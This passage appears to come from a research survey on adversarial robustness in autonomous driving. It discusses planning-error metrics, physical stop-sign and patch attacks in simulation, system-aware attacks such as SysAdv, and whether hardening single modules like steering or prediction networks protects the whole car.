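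Ego-MLP doesn't use camera images, so its planning error would stay at 0.35 metres under any attack on the cameras. By this measure it would appear to be an excellent defence, although it can't detect pedestrians. Adversarial training could likewise reduce the error under attack by teaching a model to rely less on its cameras. The linear steering model with all its weights at zero would be an extreme case, because its output wouldn't depend on the images at all.

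After MA2T training, VAD's planning error was 1.08 metres on clean images and 0.89 metres under PGD, both worse than the 0.83 metres for driving straight ahead without using camera images. The two papers appear to calculate the error in the same way, since they report 0.73 and 0.72 metres for VAD without MA2T training when its planner does not receive the car's motion directly. The blank-image test used the version whose planner does receive it, so the version in the MA2T paper may depend more on its cameras.

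The open-loop collision rate can also be misleading. UniAD has an optional final step that moves its path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. A defence could therefore lower the collision rate while making the car more likely to leave the road.

The weak measure makes it hard to show that a defence is useful, which may discourage research. But it could also encourage papers, since a model can score well without driving safely. Better tests are available, such as NAVSIM, which Bouzidi and colleagues used to attack generative planners. Researchers could also use it to test adversarially trained planners. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for a move from static training to systems that combine training and testing in a continuous loop.

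### From a fooled network to a driving error

Small changes to pixels may be the wrong threat to train against. An attacker often needs access to the car's computer to make them, and an error in one network doesn't always change how the car drives. Only 25.4% of the work surveyed by Shen and colleagues measured the effect on driving, and only 7.4% of the work on camera-based object detection did. Research on attacks against drones and speech recognition normally tested the whole system.

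In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often several detectors recognised them. They then reproduced those detection rates in a simulator with a complete modular driving system, which tracked objects, planned a path and controlled the car.

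When Wang and colleagues tested the detector alone, the strongest attack hid the stop sign in 71.2% of cases. In the full system, none of the attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The distance at which each attack worked explains the difference. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but the detector still recognised it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. At 20 frames per second, a car at 30 mph takes about seven frames to cross those five metres. The simulation removes detections at random, so the chance of missing the sign in all seven is

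0.096⁷ ≈ 0.00000008

or less than one in ten million. The tracker then remembers the sign even if the detector loses it again.

However, an attacker can take the rest of the system into account. Wang and colleagues designed an attack, SysAdv, that targets the distances that matter for braking and accounts for how the car moves. It increased the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%. A driving system that resists older attacks may therefore still fail against an attack designed for that system.

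*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar safeguards in end-to-end models. The researchers placed adversarial patches in CARLA to attack three complete driving agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, without changing the agents' code. The attacker knew the neural network's parameters but could not alter GPS or the control software.

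Some patches misled the network without making the car steer wrongly. NEAT and TCP output a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and speed. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, a fixed rule makes the car steer towards the target instead. Such rules can offer some protection without retraining, but one that corrects the car's direction doesn't prevent an unnecessary stop. Patches designed to stop the car often worked on several agents, while steering attacks needed more adjustment for each one.

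These studies weaken the case for training against pixel noise in general. Their objection applies to both detectors and end-to-end models, so it doesn't explain why end-to-end models have received less of this training. It may be why many researchers have worked on adversarial traffic instead. Mei and colleagues present that kind of training as a way to improve driving in rare, dangerous situations, so it can be useful even if nobody attacks the car.

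### Hardening single modules

If robust modules made the whole car robust, there would be less need to train end-to-end models directly. Dinashi's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (2026), tested this idea in CARLA. One network found the lane, and a second used the lane and the camera image to choose a steering angle. Dinashi attacked each network separately with FGSM and PGD.

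The steering network was the main weakness. Perturbing its input quickly caused failures, while attacks on the lane detector had to be much larger to have a similar effect. Random noise of the same size as the attacks hardly changed the steering. Adversarial training of the steering network alone reduced its sensitivity to attacks and made closed-loop driving safer.

This is direct evidence that hardening one module can protect a car, if it is the right module. A more robust lane detector would have left the main weakness in place. Lechner, Amini and colleagues found that adversarial training made driving worse, but their tests contained no attacks. The two results are compatible because the same training can help during an attack and make driving worse the rest of the time.

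In a larger model, the weakest point may be outside the planner. When Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD with noise in only one place, noise between the tracking and motion modules protected the plan most. Leaving out the noise there also did the most harm, so hardening only UniAD's planner would miss an important weakness.

*Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, shows how errors can pass from one module to the next. In one attack, ordinary objects placed near the road change the perception module's output, which leads to wrong predictions and then to dangerous plans. A second attack uses flashlights or patches beside the road to exploit a bias in mapping networks, which tend to predict symmetrical layouts even where a road forks or merges.

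The thesis argues that prediction and planning modules neither check the data they receive nor have defences of their own. The second claim is too broad, because RobustTraj and SSAT are defences for prediction. However, both are designed for small changes to a car's recorded path and don't protect against every false output from perception. To defend against its own attacks, the thesis proposes fine-tuning mapping networks on asymmetrical roads and checking whether a vehicle's reported heading is consistent over time.

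In RobustTraj's small planner test, hardening the predictor prevented all 10 crashes, which is further evidence that a robust module can help the whole car. But that planner received explicit forecasts from a separate predictor, whereas UniAD's planner receives lists of numbers that change when the modules train together. A detector that was robust on its own might therefore lose some of that robustness during joint training. Researchers could test this by starting UniAD's training from an adversarially trained camera network and then attacking the finished model.
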